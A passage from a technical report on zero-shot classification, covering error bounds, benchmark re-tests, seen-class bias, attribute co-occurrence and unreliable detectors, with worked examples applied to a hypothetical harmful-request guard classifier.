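If the new signatures are identical to the old ones, the distance is 0. If one linear classifier also fits all the data perfectly, *e* is 0 too, and the bound reduces to an ordinary learning bound of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis type, which applies when training and test items come from the same source.

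At the other extreme, every new signature is orthogonal to every old one, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries sum to 0. Romera-Paredes and Torr proved that the right side of the inequality is then greater than 1. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. They concluded that "no transfer can be done as one would expect", which is a stronger claim than their proof establishes.

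All real cases lie in between, and Romera-Paredes and Torr left open how to calculate the distance from the two sets of signatures alone. Mazzetto and colleagues later took a different approach to these cases, giving a lower bound on the unavoidable error for a given attribute table.

The argument also assumes that pictures of old and new classes come from the same distribution, an assumption similar to one Palatucci and colleagues made. Romera-Paredes and Torr acknowledge that this may often fail, but consider it a fair approximation when the signatures account for most of the change from old classes to new. The approximation would be poor for a detector that relies on a shortcut.

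*Exploring Transferable Homogeneous Groups for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) applies this kind of bound to unseen combinations of a state and an object, and calls it loose. The theorem doesn't require attributes. For a classifier that only separates harmful requests from harmless ones, the distance would be between the requests in the seen categories and those in the unseen one.

### When the signatures have nothing in common

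Two signatures are orthogonal if the products of their corresponding entries add up to 0. When all the entries in a table lie between 0 and 1, no product can be negative, so the sum is 0 only if every product is 0. Orthogonal signatures in such a table therefore have no attribute in common. When the table uses −1 for "no" and +1 for "yes", two signatures are orthogonal if they agree on exactly half of the attributes.

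For example, a table might have the columns "deceives someone", "threatens someone" and "copies a protected work". Fraud has the signature (0.9, 0.1, 0), violence has (0.1, 0.9, 0), and copyright violation, the unseen category, has (0, 0, 1). In every training list, the products for the third column are 0. The weights for that column therefore don't affect any training score, and a low training error gives no information about them. They are the only weights that affect the scores for copyright violation.

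The closed-form method sets those weights to 0, because the regulariser removes any weight that doesn't improve the fit. Under the formula for *V*, a class whose signature is orthogonal to those of all the seen classes scores exactly 0 for every input. A request for the full text of a recent novel and a request for a soup recipe would both score 0 for copyright violation. The system might still classify the novel request correctly if fraud and violence both got negative scores, but then it would probably classify the recipe request as a copyright violation too.

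That failure is specific to this method with this table, and it follows from the method's algebra. The vacuous bound alone would not prove it, because an upper limit above 1 only means there is no guarantee, and the classifier may still work well. The bound is vacuous for realistic image systems even when the signatures are identical. With 4,096 measurements per picture and 85 attributes there are 348,160 weights, and about 24,700 training pictures with 40 classes give 988,000 lists. The square-root term alone is then about 13, yet systems of roughly this size named nearly half of the unseen animals correctly.

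Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Generalized Zero-Shot Learning by Exploring the Diverse Semantics*, tested a case close to the orthogonal extreme. They trained several methods on birds and tested them on unseen classes that were either other birds or non-bird animals and scenes. They used language-model vectors of the class names as signatures, so the signatures of seen and unseen classes were dissimilar but not strictly orthogonal. Measured by the harmonic mean of accuracy on seen and unseen classes, four existing methods scored between 42.5% and 48.0% when the unseen classes were birds, and between 2.5% and 12.3% when they were not.

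Li and colleagues then added the names of the ImageNet classes to the training, without adding more pictures. Their model predicts picture measurements from a name, and the last layer of an image network already trained on ImageNet checks whether they fit that name. The score on the dissimilar classes rose to 47.4%, close to the 48.5% on unseen birds. With a much larger list of names and a network trained on the larger collection, it reached 77.6%. They removed the names of the test classes from the lists, but a list of everyday things still contains many that are related to a horse or a yard, and the image network had been trained on labelled pictures of them. The methods trained on birds alone had used the same network for their measurements, but without the names they had no link between a word like "horse" and what the network had learned.

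## The 2017 re-test of zero-shot methods

By 2017, researchers had published many zero-shot methods but had not agreed on how to test them. Xian and colleagues reviewed the published results and found that many could not be compared. For instance, Romera-Paredes and Torr had tested their closed-form method on 10 unseen scenes, while the usual split of the dataset has 72. In the re-test, the method classified 64.3% of the pictures correctly with 10 unseen scenes and 57.3% with 72, even though the second test used a newer image network. Another paper had averaged its accuracy over pictures instead of classes, which gives more weight to classes with many pictures. Averaging over classes lowered its score on animals from 84.7% to 82.0%.

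Xian and colleagues therefore ran 13 methods under the same conditions. Every method received the same 2,048 measurements of each picture from an image network called ResNet-101. Each method's settings had to be tuned on seen classes set aside for tuning, because using the unseen classes would have let the test data influence the settings.

They used four existing collections with attribute tables:

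| Collection | Pictures | Seen / unseen classes | Attributes | Unseen classes in the network's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 30,475 | 40 / 10 | 85 | 6 |
| Objects | 15,339 | 20 / 12 | 64 | 7 |
| Birds | 11,788 | 150 / 50 | 312 | 1 |
| Scenes | 14,340 | 645 / 72 | 102 | 6 |

They also built a second animal collection, Animals with Attributes 2, because copyright prevented them from distributing the original photographs, which researchers needed to run new networks. It has 37,322 freely licensed pictures of the same 50 animals and uses the same attribute table. The re-test's animal scores below come from this second collection.

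### Unseen classes in the pretraining data

The last column of the table concerns a flaw that Xian and colleagues found in the existing tests. ResNet-101, the network that supplied the image measurements, had been trained on labelled ImageNet pictures of 1,000 classes, including six of the ten "unseen" animals: chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus. The zero-shot method received no labelled pictures of these animals, but the network had already learned to recognise them. The only bird affected was the Indigo Bunting, which Wah and Belongie had used as their example of a class with a description but no pictures.

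Xian and colleagues noticed that every method did better on the unseen classes that overlapped with the 1,000 pretraining classes than on the other unseen classes. They proposed new splits between seen and unseen classes, with no unseen class among the 1,000. ISTA, which distributes the animal data, now asks people who use pretrained networks to use only the new split. Xian and colleagues later corrected a fault in that split and reported no significant change in the results.

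The table compares four methods on the two splits. Three appeared in the previous sections. The fourth, the semantic autoencoder, is a linear method that must also reconstruct a picture's measurements from its attribute scores.

| Method | Animals, original split | Animals, new split | Birds, original split | Birds, new split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Attribute Prediction | 58.7% | 46.1% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
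| Label embedding | 80.3% | 62.5% | 53.2% | 54.9% |
| Closed-form method | 75.6% | 58.6% | 55.1% | 51.9% |
| Semantic autoencoder | 80.7% | 54.1% | 33.4% | 33.3% |

The four methods lost between 13 and 27 points on animals. The scores changed little on birds, where only one of the 50 unseen classes had overlapped. The semantic autoencoder fell from first to eighth among the 13 methods on animals, so the choice of split affected the ranking as well as the scores.

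Contamination would produce this pattern, but the new split also changed which animals the methods had to name, and the new ten may be harder. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning*, found that 76% of the 50 animals were among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which left only about a dozen from which to pick the ten. They also argued that results from a single split are unreliable, and gave their own dataset five splits.

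A cleaner experiment keeps the test classes fixed and trains the network twice, once with those classes in the training data and once without. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) did this with a collection of office objects and found only a marginal difference. Its task was different, discovering new classes without descriptions of them, so the result doesn't settle the question for animals, but it does make it harder to attribute the whole drop to contamination. The old animal scores were probably too high, but the table doesn't show by how much.

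Xian and colleagues also ran ten of the methods on ImageNet, with 1,000 seen classes and about 20,000 unseen ones. No attribute table exists for that many classes, so they used signatures that a language model had learned for the class names from Wikipedia. The best method was right 9.3% of the time when the candidates were the 1,509 unseen classes closest to the seen ones in ImageNet's hierarchy, and 1.0% when they were all 20,000. Part of that fall comes from having more candidates, but the kind of class also matters. With 500 candidates each time, the same method scored 15.8% on the classes with the most pictures and 5.8% on those with the fewest.

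### When seen classes are also possible answers

All these scores come from the classic test. In deployment, nothing indicates in advance that a picture shows an unseen class, so generalized zero-shot learning is the more realistic test. For this test, researchers measure accuracy separately on pictures of unseen classes (*u*) and new pictures of seen classes (*s*).

For the animals, with the new split, the results were:

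| Method | Unseen animals, only unseen answers allowed | *u*, all answers allowed | *s*, all answers allowed | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Attribute Prediction | 46.1% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 0.0% |
| Label embedding | 62.5% | 14.0% | 81.8% | 23.9% |
| Closed-form method | 58.6% | 5.9% | 77.8% | 11.0% |
| Semantic autoencoder | 54.1% | 1.1% | 82.2% | 2.2% |

The last column is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which Xian and colleagues proposed as the overall score:

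*H* = 2*us* / (*u* + *s*)

The harmonic mean for label embedding is 2 × 14.0 × 81.8 / (14.0 + 81.8) = 2,290.4 / 95.8 = 23.9. The ordinary average would be 47.9, which is misleadingly high for a system that gets six out of seven unseen animals wrong. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers and is 0 if either is 0.

Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues had already found the same collapse in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (2016). The most striking case was a method that builds classifiers for unseen classes from parts learned on seen ones. On the original animal pictures and split, its accuracy on unseen animals fell from 73.4% to 0.4% once seen animals were also possible answers, while its accuracy on seen animals stayed at 81.0%. The method could still tell unseen animals apart, but it almost never labelled a picture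 as one of them.

### The cause, and subtracting a constant

Chao and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the scores. Training raises a seen class's score on its own examples and lowers it on examples of the other seen classes, but there are no examples of unseen classes on which to lower it. For example, if the labelled requests concern only fraud and violence, training never teaches the system that a request containing a threat can be something other than violence. Palatucci and colleagues had encountered the same bias in their brain-scan experiment.

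Chao and colleagues propose a simple remedy called calibrated stacking. They subtract a constant, γ, from the score of every seen class and then choose the highest score as before.

Suppose the extortion letter scores 1.2 for violence, 0.6 for fraud, 1.0 for extortion and 0.1 for copyright violation. The system answers "violence". Subtracting γ = 0.3 from the two seen classes lowers violence to 0.9 and fraud to 0.3, so the system correctly answers "extortion". But a request for help injuring somebody might score 1.3 for violence and 1.1 for extortion. The subtraction lowers violence to 1.0, so the system wrongly answers "extortion".

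Raising γ therefore increases accuracy on unseen classes and reduces it on seen ones. A very large γ rules out the seen classes altogether, as in the classic test, and a very negative one rules out the unseen classes. Chao and colleagues plotted the two accuracies against each other for all values of γ and used the area under the curve, which is at most 1, as their measure. The method whose accuracy had fallen to 0.4% scored 0.583 on animals and 0.356 on birds by this measure.

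Chao and colleagues compared this with novelty detection, which first decides whether a picture belongs to any seen class and then chooses only among the seen classes or only among the unseen ones. With the better of two novelty detectors, the same method scored 0.424 on animals and 0.224 on birds. They suggest that the detectors did worse because they model the seen classes as a single group and ignore the differences between them.

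Calibration can't make up for poor signatures, however. In a test with 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen ImageNet classes, calibrated stacking with word vectors as signatures reached an area of only 0.04. Chao and colleagues then replaced each class's word vector with the average measurements of some of its pictures. One picture per class doubled the area to 0.08, and 100 pictures raised it to 0.25. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled pictures of all 2,000 classes reached 0.35. So most of the gap between 0.04 and 0.35 arose because the word vectors described the look of the classes badly. Using picture averages is not a zero-shot method, because it requires examples of the unseen classes, but it indicates how good a signature could be.

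### An unseen harm against a benign class

A guard classifier can have the same problem in a different form. It has labelled examples of both "harmful" and "benign" requests, but none of the kind of harm that the extortion letter belongs to. The benign examples, meanwhile, may include thousands of ordinary letters, some to neighbours and some asking for money. Nothing in training lowered the benign score on extortion requests, so the classifier may well label the letter benign, for the same reason that a model labels a picture of an unseen animal as a seen one.

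Labelling a harmful request benign is a worse mistake here than confusing two harms, because the guard then lets the request through. A test that contains only harmful requests and measures how often the guard picks the right category would miss this, just as the classic zero-shot test missed the collapse of *u*.

The remedy also applies to the guard. Suppose the guard gives the letter a probability of 0.35 for harmful and 0.65 for benign. Subtracting 0.4 from the benign side leaves 0.25, so the guard flags the letter. Because the two probabilities sum to 1, this is the same as lowering the threshold for flagging from 0.5 to 0.3. The lower threshold also causes false alarms, such as flagging a blunt invoice reminder with a probability of 0.32 for harmful.

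If the guard scores extortion requests higher than most benign ones but below the threshold, AUC is high and recall is low, and a lower threshold will catch them. If AUC is close to 0.5, no threshold will help. It is therefore useful to have both AUC and recall for a held-out category.

The bias could be much milder for the guard than in the table of animal scores. An unseen animal is a separate class with no training examples, whereas extortion belongs to the class "harmful", for which the guard has already seen examples of fraud and violence. How mild the bias is depends on how closely the new harm resembles the labelled harms and how closely it resembles the benign requests.

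### What "unseen" means after pretraining on the web

In the new splits, none of the unseen classes is among the 1,000 ImageNet categories. This is a reasonable precaution for a network trained only on those categories, but it does little for a model trained on much of the web. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with captions. A caption that mentions a giraffe gives the model much of the same information as a label.

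*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, checked the training data for copies of test pictures. It found a median overlap of 2.2% across its test collections and a maximum of 21.5%. This eases the concern about memorised pictures, but it doesn't show whether the classes were new to the model. A test photograph of a giraffe can be absent from the training data while thousands of other giraffe photographs are present. Outsiders can't check for those because the training data is not public, as *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) notes.

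Researchers can train similar models on data they control. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP models only on natural photographs and compared them with models trained on equally large samples of ordinary web images, which also include renditions such as drawings. The models trained only on photographs did about as well or better on natural photographs, but their relative accuracy on most of the rendition tests was around 0.4, where 1 would mean no loss. So a good part of CLIP's apparent ability to cope with unfamiliar styles came from having those styles in its training data. The experiment withheld styles rather than classes, but there is no obvious reason why classes would be different.

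Unlabelled examples of the unseen classes can improve accuracy considerably. One of the 13 methods in the 2017 re-test, which models each class as a distribution of measurements, named 63.8% of the unseen animals correctly. It reached 78.6% when Xian and colleagues also gave it unlabelled pictures of those animals. They considered it unfair to compare such results with those of methods that weren't given the pictures.

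A strict test would require items that pretraining cannot have covered. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) comes close by using only concept combinations that don't occur in the pretraining data, though the individual concepts may still be common there.

Language models raise the same difficulty, because their pretraining text contains plenty about extortion. If a guard built on such a model recognises extortion after training on labelled fraud and violence, the result supports only the claim that labels for some harms were enough for the model to apply what it had already learned about another. That ability is often what a company needs, but the result is weaker evidence about how the guard would handle a harm that nobody had written about when pretraining ended, such as a scam that depends on a new payment system.

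### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these collections and their attribute tables. *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* (2025) tests on the birds, animals and scenes with the same 312, 85 and 102 attributes, and reports *H*. *Semantic-Inductive Attribute Selection for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) uses five collections. People annotated the attributes for four of them, and a network generated those for the fifth, a set of flowers, from written descriptions.

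*Multi-Granularity Mutual Refinement Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) claimed the best results to date on birds and animals. The table compares them with label embedding's results in the 2017 re-test.

| | Label embedding, 2017 | Multi-Granularity network, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, only unseen answers allowed | 62.5% | 71.5% |
| Animals, *u* | 14.0% | 64.6% |
| Animals, *H* | 23.9% | 73.3% |
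| Birds, only unseen answers allowed | 54.9% | 81.5% |
| Birds, *H* | 34.4% | 75.9% |

On animals, the classic score rose by only nine points, while *u* more than quadrupled. An *H* of 73.3% with a *u* of 64.6% implies an *s* of about 85%, only slightly above the 81.8% of 2017. Nearly all of the improvement in *H* therefore came from reducing the bias towards seen classes. Allowing seen animals as answers now lowers accuracy on unseen ones by about 7 points, down from 48. However, *Prototype-Guided Curriculum Learning for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that many existing methods are still much more accurate on seen classes than on unseen ones.

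Other work has replaced the table with text. *CAST* (2026) extends ready-made image classifiers to new classes using CLIP's text encoder, which turns words into numbers. In the classic test it mostly scored between 60% and 80% on unseen animals, but only 22% to 36% on unseen birds. According to the paper, the unseen animals share broad attributes with the seen classes, whereas the seen classes largely lack the fine distinctions between bird species. The animal scores also need some caution, because CLIP's text encoder learned from captioned web pictures, which the 2017 splits were not designed to exclude.

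## When attributes say little about the category

A system can misclassify examples of unseen categories even when its attribute table for them is complete. The attributes may be about as common in one category as in another, or they may differ considerably between categories but be hard to detect. Two attributes may also always occur together in the training data, so that no detector can learn to tell them apart. Each problem needs a different remedy, but a test score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

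### The error that perfect detectors leave

If every detector is always right, the system knows exactly which attributes an item has, and any remaining errors come from the table. Mazzetto and colleagues worked out how large these errors can be. The table gives how often each attribute occurs in each category, but not how the attributes occur together within a category. Many different populations of items therefore fit the same table, and some are much easier to classify than others.

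Their measure, *Q*, takes two steps:

1. For one population that fits the table, find the rule from attributes to categories that makes the fewest errors.
2. Do the same for every other population that fits the table. *Q* is the largest of the resulting error rates.

In symbols, with *p* for a population and *g* for a rule,

*Q* = max over *p* of min over *g* of error(*g*, *p*).

A system that has only the table can't guarantee an error below *Q*, because the table doesn't identify the population the system will be applied to. Its error can still be lower if that population is one of the easier ones.

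The paper's example has two equally common categories and two attributes, and each attribute occurs in half the items of each category. In one population that fits this table, items in the first category have both attributes or neither, while items in the second have exactly one. Counting the attributes always gives the right category. In another population that also fits the table, items in both categories have both attributes or neither, with equal probability. No rule can do better than guessing in that population, so *Q* is 50%.

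For larger tables, *Q* can be computed with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the constraints are all weighted sums of the variables. Each combination of an attribute pattern and a category has one variable, the probability that an item has that pattern and belongs to that category. The constraints are that the attribute frequencies match the table and that the categories are equally common. The best rule chooses the most probable category for each pattern, so its accuracy is the sum of each pattern's largest probability. The program finds the population that minimises this sum, and the minimum is 1 − *Q*.

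Each added attribute doubles the number of patterns. With 10 categories and 15 attributes there are 327,680 probabilities, which a computer can handle. With the 85 attributes of the animal collection there would be about 4 × 10²⁶. If nobody knows how common an attribute is in some category, the program can leave out that constraint.

Mazzetto and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight. The table alone is enough to compute a partly random rule whose expected error is at most *Q* on every population that fits the table.

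### Why more attributes need not help

For two equally common categories, there is a short formula:

*Q* = ½ (1 − largest gap)

An attribute's gap is the difference between its frequencies in the two categories. Suppose the attribute with the largest gap occurs in a share α of the first category and a smaller share β of the second. A rule that uses only this attribute assigns every item that has it to the first category and every other item to the second. The rule misclassifies a share 1 − α of the first category and β of the second, so its error is ½(1 − α) + ½β, which equals the formula. The other attributes don't affect this error, however they are distributed.

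That shows the error need never exceed *Q*. For the other half of the proof, Mazzetto and colleagues add the remaining attributes one at a time and construct a population in which none of them improves on the single-attribute rule. So adding an attribute lowers the guaranteed error only if its gap is larger than those of all the previous attributes.

An invented table for harmful and benign requests illustrates this:

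| Attribute | Harmful | Benign | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an injury | 30% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Asks for instructions | 70% | 55% | 0.15 |
| Asks how to stay unnoticed | 25% | 5% | 0.20 |

The largest gap is 0.20, so *Q* is ½ × 0.80 = 40%. Guessing gives 50%. The following population fits the table and reaches this error:

| Attributes present | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 25% | 5% |
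| Injury and instructions | 5% | 5% |
| Instructions only | 40% | 45% |
| None | 30% | 45% |

The best classifier here flags every request that mentions an injury. It misses 70% of the harmful requests and flags 10% of the benign ones, an average error rate of 40%. Checking whether a request is about staying unnoticed doesn't help, because every such request also mentions an injury. Requests for instructions are somewhat more common among harmful requests, but most of them mention no injury, and the ones that don't are slightly more likely to be benign.

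If the attributes were independent within each class, the best rule would flag any request that mentions an injury or asks how to stay unnoticed. It would miss 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the harmful requests and flag 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5% of the benign ones, for an error of 33.5%, which is better but still poor. The error can be lower if the attributes are not independent. If no harmful request had both attributes, and every benign request about staying unnoticed also mentioned an injury, the same rule would miss 45% of the harmful requests and flag 10% of the benign ones, for an error of 27.5%.

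A single strong attribute improves the guarantee far more. If "would cheat or injure somebody" occurs in 85% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones, its gap is 0.80 and *Q* falls to 10%. Twenty-five weak attributes, each as common as mentions of an injury, would give an error of about 9% if they were independent, but 40% in the worst case.

All these percentages are calculated as if harmful and benign requests were equally common. Harmful requests are rare in real traffic, so it is more useful to read each figure as the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of benign requests flagged.

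With more than two categories, the two-category formula still gives a quick lower bound on *Q*. Mazzetto and colleagues sort the categories into pairs, add up the values of *Q* for the pairs and multiply by 2/*k*, where *k* is the number of categories. In the table of four harms at the start of the report, the largest gap between fraud and copyright violation is 0.8, as is the largest gap between violence and extortion. Each pair has a *Q* of 10%, so the lower bound is 2/4 × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Even with perfect detectors, no method could guarantee an error below 10% from that table.

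### Tests on real and adversarial data

Mazzetto and colleagues compared *Q* with the errors of several methods, including Direct Attribute Prediction, label embedding and the closed-form method, on the usual picture collections of animals, objects, birds and scenes. They used at most 15 attributes at a time because the linear program grows quickly. They chose these by repeatedly adding the attribute that lowered *Q* the most, which requires the table but no pictures of the unseen classes. On the objects, the methods did about as well with the 15 chosen attributes as with all 64.

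The real errors could be far above *Q*, but on birds and scenes they roughly followed its trend, falling as attributes were added. The researchers think the difference came mainly from the detectors, which had learned from seen classes and did not carry over perfectly to unseen ones. *Q* doesn't include such errors because it is calculated as if the detectors were perfect.

A second experiment removed the detectors' errors by giving the methods the true attributes as input. For each collection, the researchers generated artificial training and test items from the population that reaches *Q*. The methods' errors were now close to *Q*, and none fell below it. This confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about photographs, because the researchers built the data so that no rule could do better. How close real categories come to the worst case is still unknown.

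The bound also helped predict which classes a system would confuse. The researchers calculated *Q* for every pair of unseen classes and checked whether the methods' mistakes fell on the pairs with high values. They divided the average *Q* of the confused pairs by the average over all pairs, so random mistakes would give a ratio of 1. The ratio was between about 3 and 5 in every case except the semantic autoencoder on the objects, which had a ratio of 1.2 and named only 16.5% of those pictures correctly.

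Random mistakes are an easy standard to beat, though. Similar animals tend to have similar signatures and to look alike, so a system might confuse them for either reason. Still, anyone with a table of harms can run this check before collecting any labelled examples of the unseen harms. A high value for a pair means that the table needs another column.

### Detectors that are often wrong

An attribute with a large gap is of little use if no detector can find it. Suppose a detector returns "yes" for 60% of the requests that have the attribute and 20% of those that don't. The rates of "yes" in the two categories then differ by the original gap multiplied by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. For "would cheat or injure somebody", the gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.32, and the lowest error this detector alone can guarantee rises from 10% to 34%. This assumes that the detector is equally reliable in both categories.

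Direct Attribute Prediction uses each detector's confidence about a particular picture, but not how often that detector has been wrong before. Jayaraman and Grauman (2014), in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, proposed building the detectors' error rates into the classifier while it trains. They used a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose answers are averaged. Each fork in a tree sends the picture left or right depending on whether one attribute score is above a threshold.

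Jayaraman and Grauman have no pictures of the unseen classes, so they train the forest on the classes' signatures. For each class, they grow 100 trees that separate its signature from all the others. One tree would be enough if the detectors were perfect, but with real detectors a single mistake near the top sends a picture down the wrong branch.

They solve this by dividing each signature between the branches in proportion to the detector's error rates. In their example, elephants are grey, but the detector for "grey" recognises only 60% of grey things, so 0.6 of the elephant signature goes down the "grey" branch and 0.4 down the other. For an animal that isn't grey, the share that goes down the "grey" branch is the detector's false positive rate. By the bottom of the tree, fractions of a single signature have spread out much as a collection of real elephant pictures would.

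The detectors' reliability affects which attributes the trees use. Training selects the fork that most reduces uncertainty about the class, measured in bits. Suppose extortion has two attributes that violence lacks, "seeks money" and "attacks a reputation". With perfect detectors, a fork on either attribute would distinguish the two classes completely, reducing uncertainty by 1 bit. But suppose the money detector returns "yes" for 90% of requests with the attribute and 10% of those without, and the reputation detector does so for 55% and 50%. The money fork then reduces uncertainty by 0.53 bits and the reputation fork by 0.002, so training selects the money fork. A fork whose detector returned "yes" equally often with and without its attribute would not reduce uncertainty at all.

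To measure the error rates, Jayaraman and Grauman set aside 20% of the pictures with attribute labels. They also pass these pictures down the tree, and each fork uses the error rates on the pictures that reach it. This helps with the double-counting example of the zebra in the river. Once the detector for "lives in water" returns "yes", many of the remaining pictures contain water. The detector for "swims" will return "yes" for most of them, whether or not the animal swims, so using it adds little.

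A signature doesn't fit every picture, as with the close-up of a horse's head. To allow for this, the researchers added copies of each signature with 15% of the "yes" values changed to "no" for animals and 30% for objects. Scenes needed no changes, perhaps because their attributes describe the whole place and rarely disappear from view.

The table gives the share of pictures from unseen classes that each version named correctly:

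| Method | Animals | Objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Attribute Prediction | 40.5% | 18.1% | 52.5% |
| Forest that trusts its detectors | 36.7% | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Forest with one set of error rates | 40.0% | 24.3% | 47.5% |
| Forest with error rates for each fork | 41.9% | 24.8% | 56.2% |
| The same, with altered signatures | 43.0% | 26.0% | 56.2% |
| The same, with error rates from the unseen classes | 54.2% | 33.5% | 66.7% |

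Including the detectors' error rates more than tripled the forest's accuracy on scenes. The forest's advantage over Direct Attribute Prediction was smallest on animals, at 2.5 points, but it grew to about 8 points when both methods had only 500 pictures to learn the attributes from. This would be expected if the forest's strength is coping with bad detectors. The closed-form method, published a year later, did better than the forest on animals and scenes but worse on objects, so modelling the detectors' errors is not always better than training the attributes and classes together.

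The last row uses attribute-labelled pictures of the unseen classes to measure the error rates, so it is not a zero-shot result. It shows that the forest lost between 7 and 11 points because detectors make different mistakes on new classes than on familiar ones. Jayaraman and Grauman tried to close this gap by measuring the error rates on the seen classes most similar to the unseen ones, but this had almost no effect. For a guard classifier, these results suggest that even a few labelled examples of a new harm would be valuable for checking the detectors, as well as for training.

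### Attributes that always occur together

Jayaraman and Grauman also ask how a system could learn "furry" and "brown" separately if it has seen only furry brown bears. For example, if the training pictures show brown bears, which have both attributes, and dolphins, which have neither, the "furry" and "brown" detectors receive the same label for every picture. If they also use the same training method, they learn the same thing.

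Now suppose the unseen animals are the polar bear, which is furry but not brown, and the walrus, which we can describe as brown but not furry. The signatures differ in both columns, so *Q* is 0. The detectors may also make no errors on new pictures of brown bears and dolphins. But on any picture, both detectors return the same value, so the two signatures always match equally well. Neither the table nor a test on seen animals would reveal this problem.

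When two attributes occur together in the training examples, a shared detector may learn the easier one instead of the intended one. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) describes an experiment that tests which of two attributes is easier to learn. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish photographs of faces with both attributes from photographs with neither, using equal numbers of each. They then tested it on a set in which all four combinations were equally common, and measured how well its scores predicted each attribute. The attribute it predicts better is the easier one to learn. If colour is easier to learn than texture, a detector for "furry" trained only on brown bears and dolphins will probably respond to brown and miss polar bears.

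Most real collections have a few exceptions to the pattern. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection with 2,209 pictures of skis with a person and only 29 of skis without one. A classifier trained on these may fail to recognise skis on their own. The same happens with attributes. In a collection of clothing, the "trapeze" cut usually comes with stripes, so a classifier has trouble recognising it in floral fabric.

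To find such cases, Singh and colleagues divide the classifier's average score for "ski" on pictures of skis with a person by its average score on pictures of skis without one. If the averages were 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio would be 4, a sign that the classifier depends heavily on the person. To reduce this dependence, they split the network's features into two halves. When a training picture shows skis alone, only the first half learns from it, and the second half is held at its recent average. The picture also gets extra weight, in this case √(2,209 / 29), or about 8.7. All other pictures train both halves. The researchers report large improvements in recognising objects that appear without their usual context, and no loss when that context is present.

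This works because there are 29 exceptions, the pictures of skis alone. Without them, the first half would have nothing special to learn from, and the ratio could not be calculated. The brown bear example would need a furry animal that isn't brown, or a brown one that isn't furry.

The animal photographs used in zero-shot research have a similar flaw. Zhao and colleagues found people in more than 10% of the pictures for 30% of the classes, and in more than 35% of the pictures of oxen and horses. Lions and some dogs look alike and share many attributes, but dogs appear with people far more often, so a system could tell them apart by checking for a person and score well without learning much about dogs. The researchers' own collection mostly avoids this by using pictures with a single object in the foreground, but such pictures can't separate attributes of the same animal, such as its fur and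 its colour.

Another approach is to accept that some attributes occur together. In *Learning Discriminative Latent Attributes for Zero-Shot Classification*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues combine the named attributes into new ones, such as "furry and black" or "furry and white". They reason that furry animals look very different from one another, whereas furry black animals vary less and are easier to detect. Training balances three goals: the new attributes must describe the picture measurements well, be weighted sums of the named attributes, and distinguish the seen classes. The weighted sums provide signatures for unseen classes. The method should help when an unseen class has a familiar combination of attributes, but it gives no information about combinations that break the pattern, because the training data contain no information about them.

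Which attributes occur together can also change between training and use. *A Solution to Co-occurrence Bias* (2023) describes a collection of pedestrian images, mostly taken in summer, in which short sleeves rarely occur with trousers. A system that learned this pattern would make mistakes in another season or country. The paper therefore argues for learning each attribute from features that carry as little information as possible about the others.

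### Rare combinations in web-scale training

A model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures has seen far more combinations, so one might expect the problem to disappear. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested this with CLIP models trained on a public collection of 400 million pictures and captions. For each pair of words, they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

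PMI = log [ p(both words) / (p(first word) × p(second word)) ].

The PMI is 0 if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and negative if they occur together less often. It therefore distinguishes words that occur together less than expected from pairs that are rare only because the words themselves are rare.

They then generated 200,000 artificial pictures, each showing an object from ImageNet's classes alongside something else, and asked CLIP to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy rose with the pair's PMI, with a correlation of 0.97. It was 14 points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Larger models narrowed this gap only slightly, from 14.8 points for the smallest of four models to 13.4 for the largest.

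The image generator might draw unusual pairs less clearly, which would exaggerate the effect, although the researchers found its pictures realistic. They also ran a test that avoids most of this problem, in which they pasted a small picture of a second thing into real photographs, covering at most 10% of the image. Accuracy was still 10 points lower for the least common pairs than for the most common ones. Further training on pictures edited this way reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited pictures, but had little effect on the fully artificial ones. The model had apparently learned to cope with pasted pictures rather than with unusual combinations in general.

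The effect is a partial loss of accuracy. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* found that frequencies in the pretraining data predict how well CLIP does even on combinations of objects that never occurred together in that data. Both studies concern objects, which are easier to identify in captions than abstract properties. The effect is harder to check for harmful requests, because nobody has a reliable count of how often, say, a polite tone and a threat occur together in a language model's training text.

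### Declining to answer

A system that can't tell two categories apart could pass the item to a person. In *Selective Zero-Shot Classification with Augmented Attributes*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2018) studied zero-shot classifiers that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. They measured coverage, the share of items the classifier answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If a classifier answers all 100 items it is given and gets 25 wrong, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 25%. If it answers only the 60 items it is most confident about and gets 6 wrong, its coverage falls to 60% and its risk to 10%.

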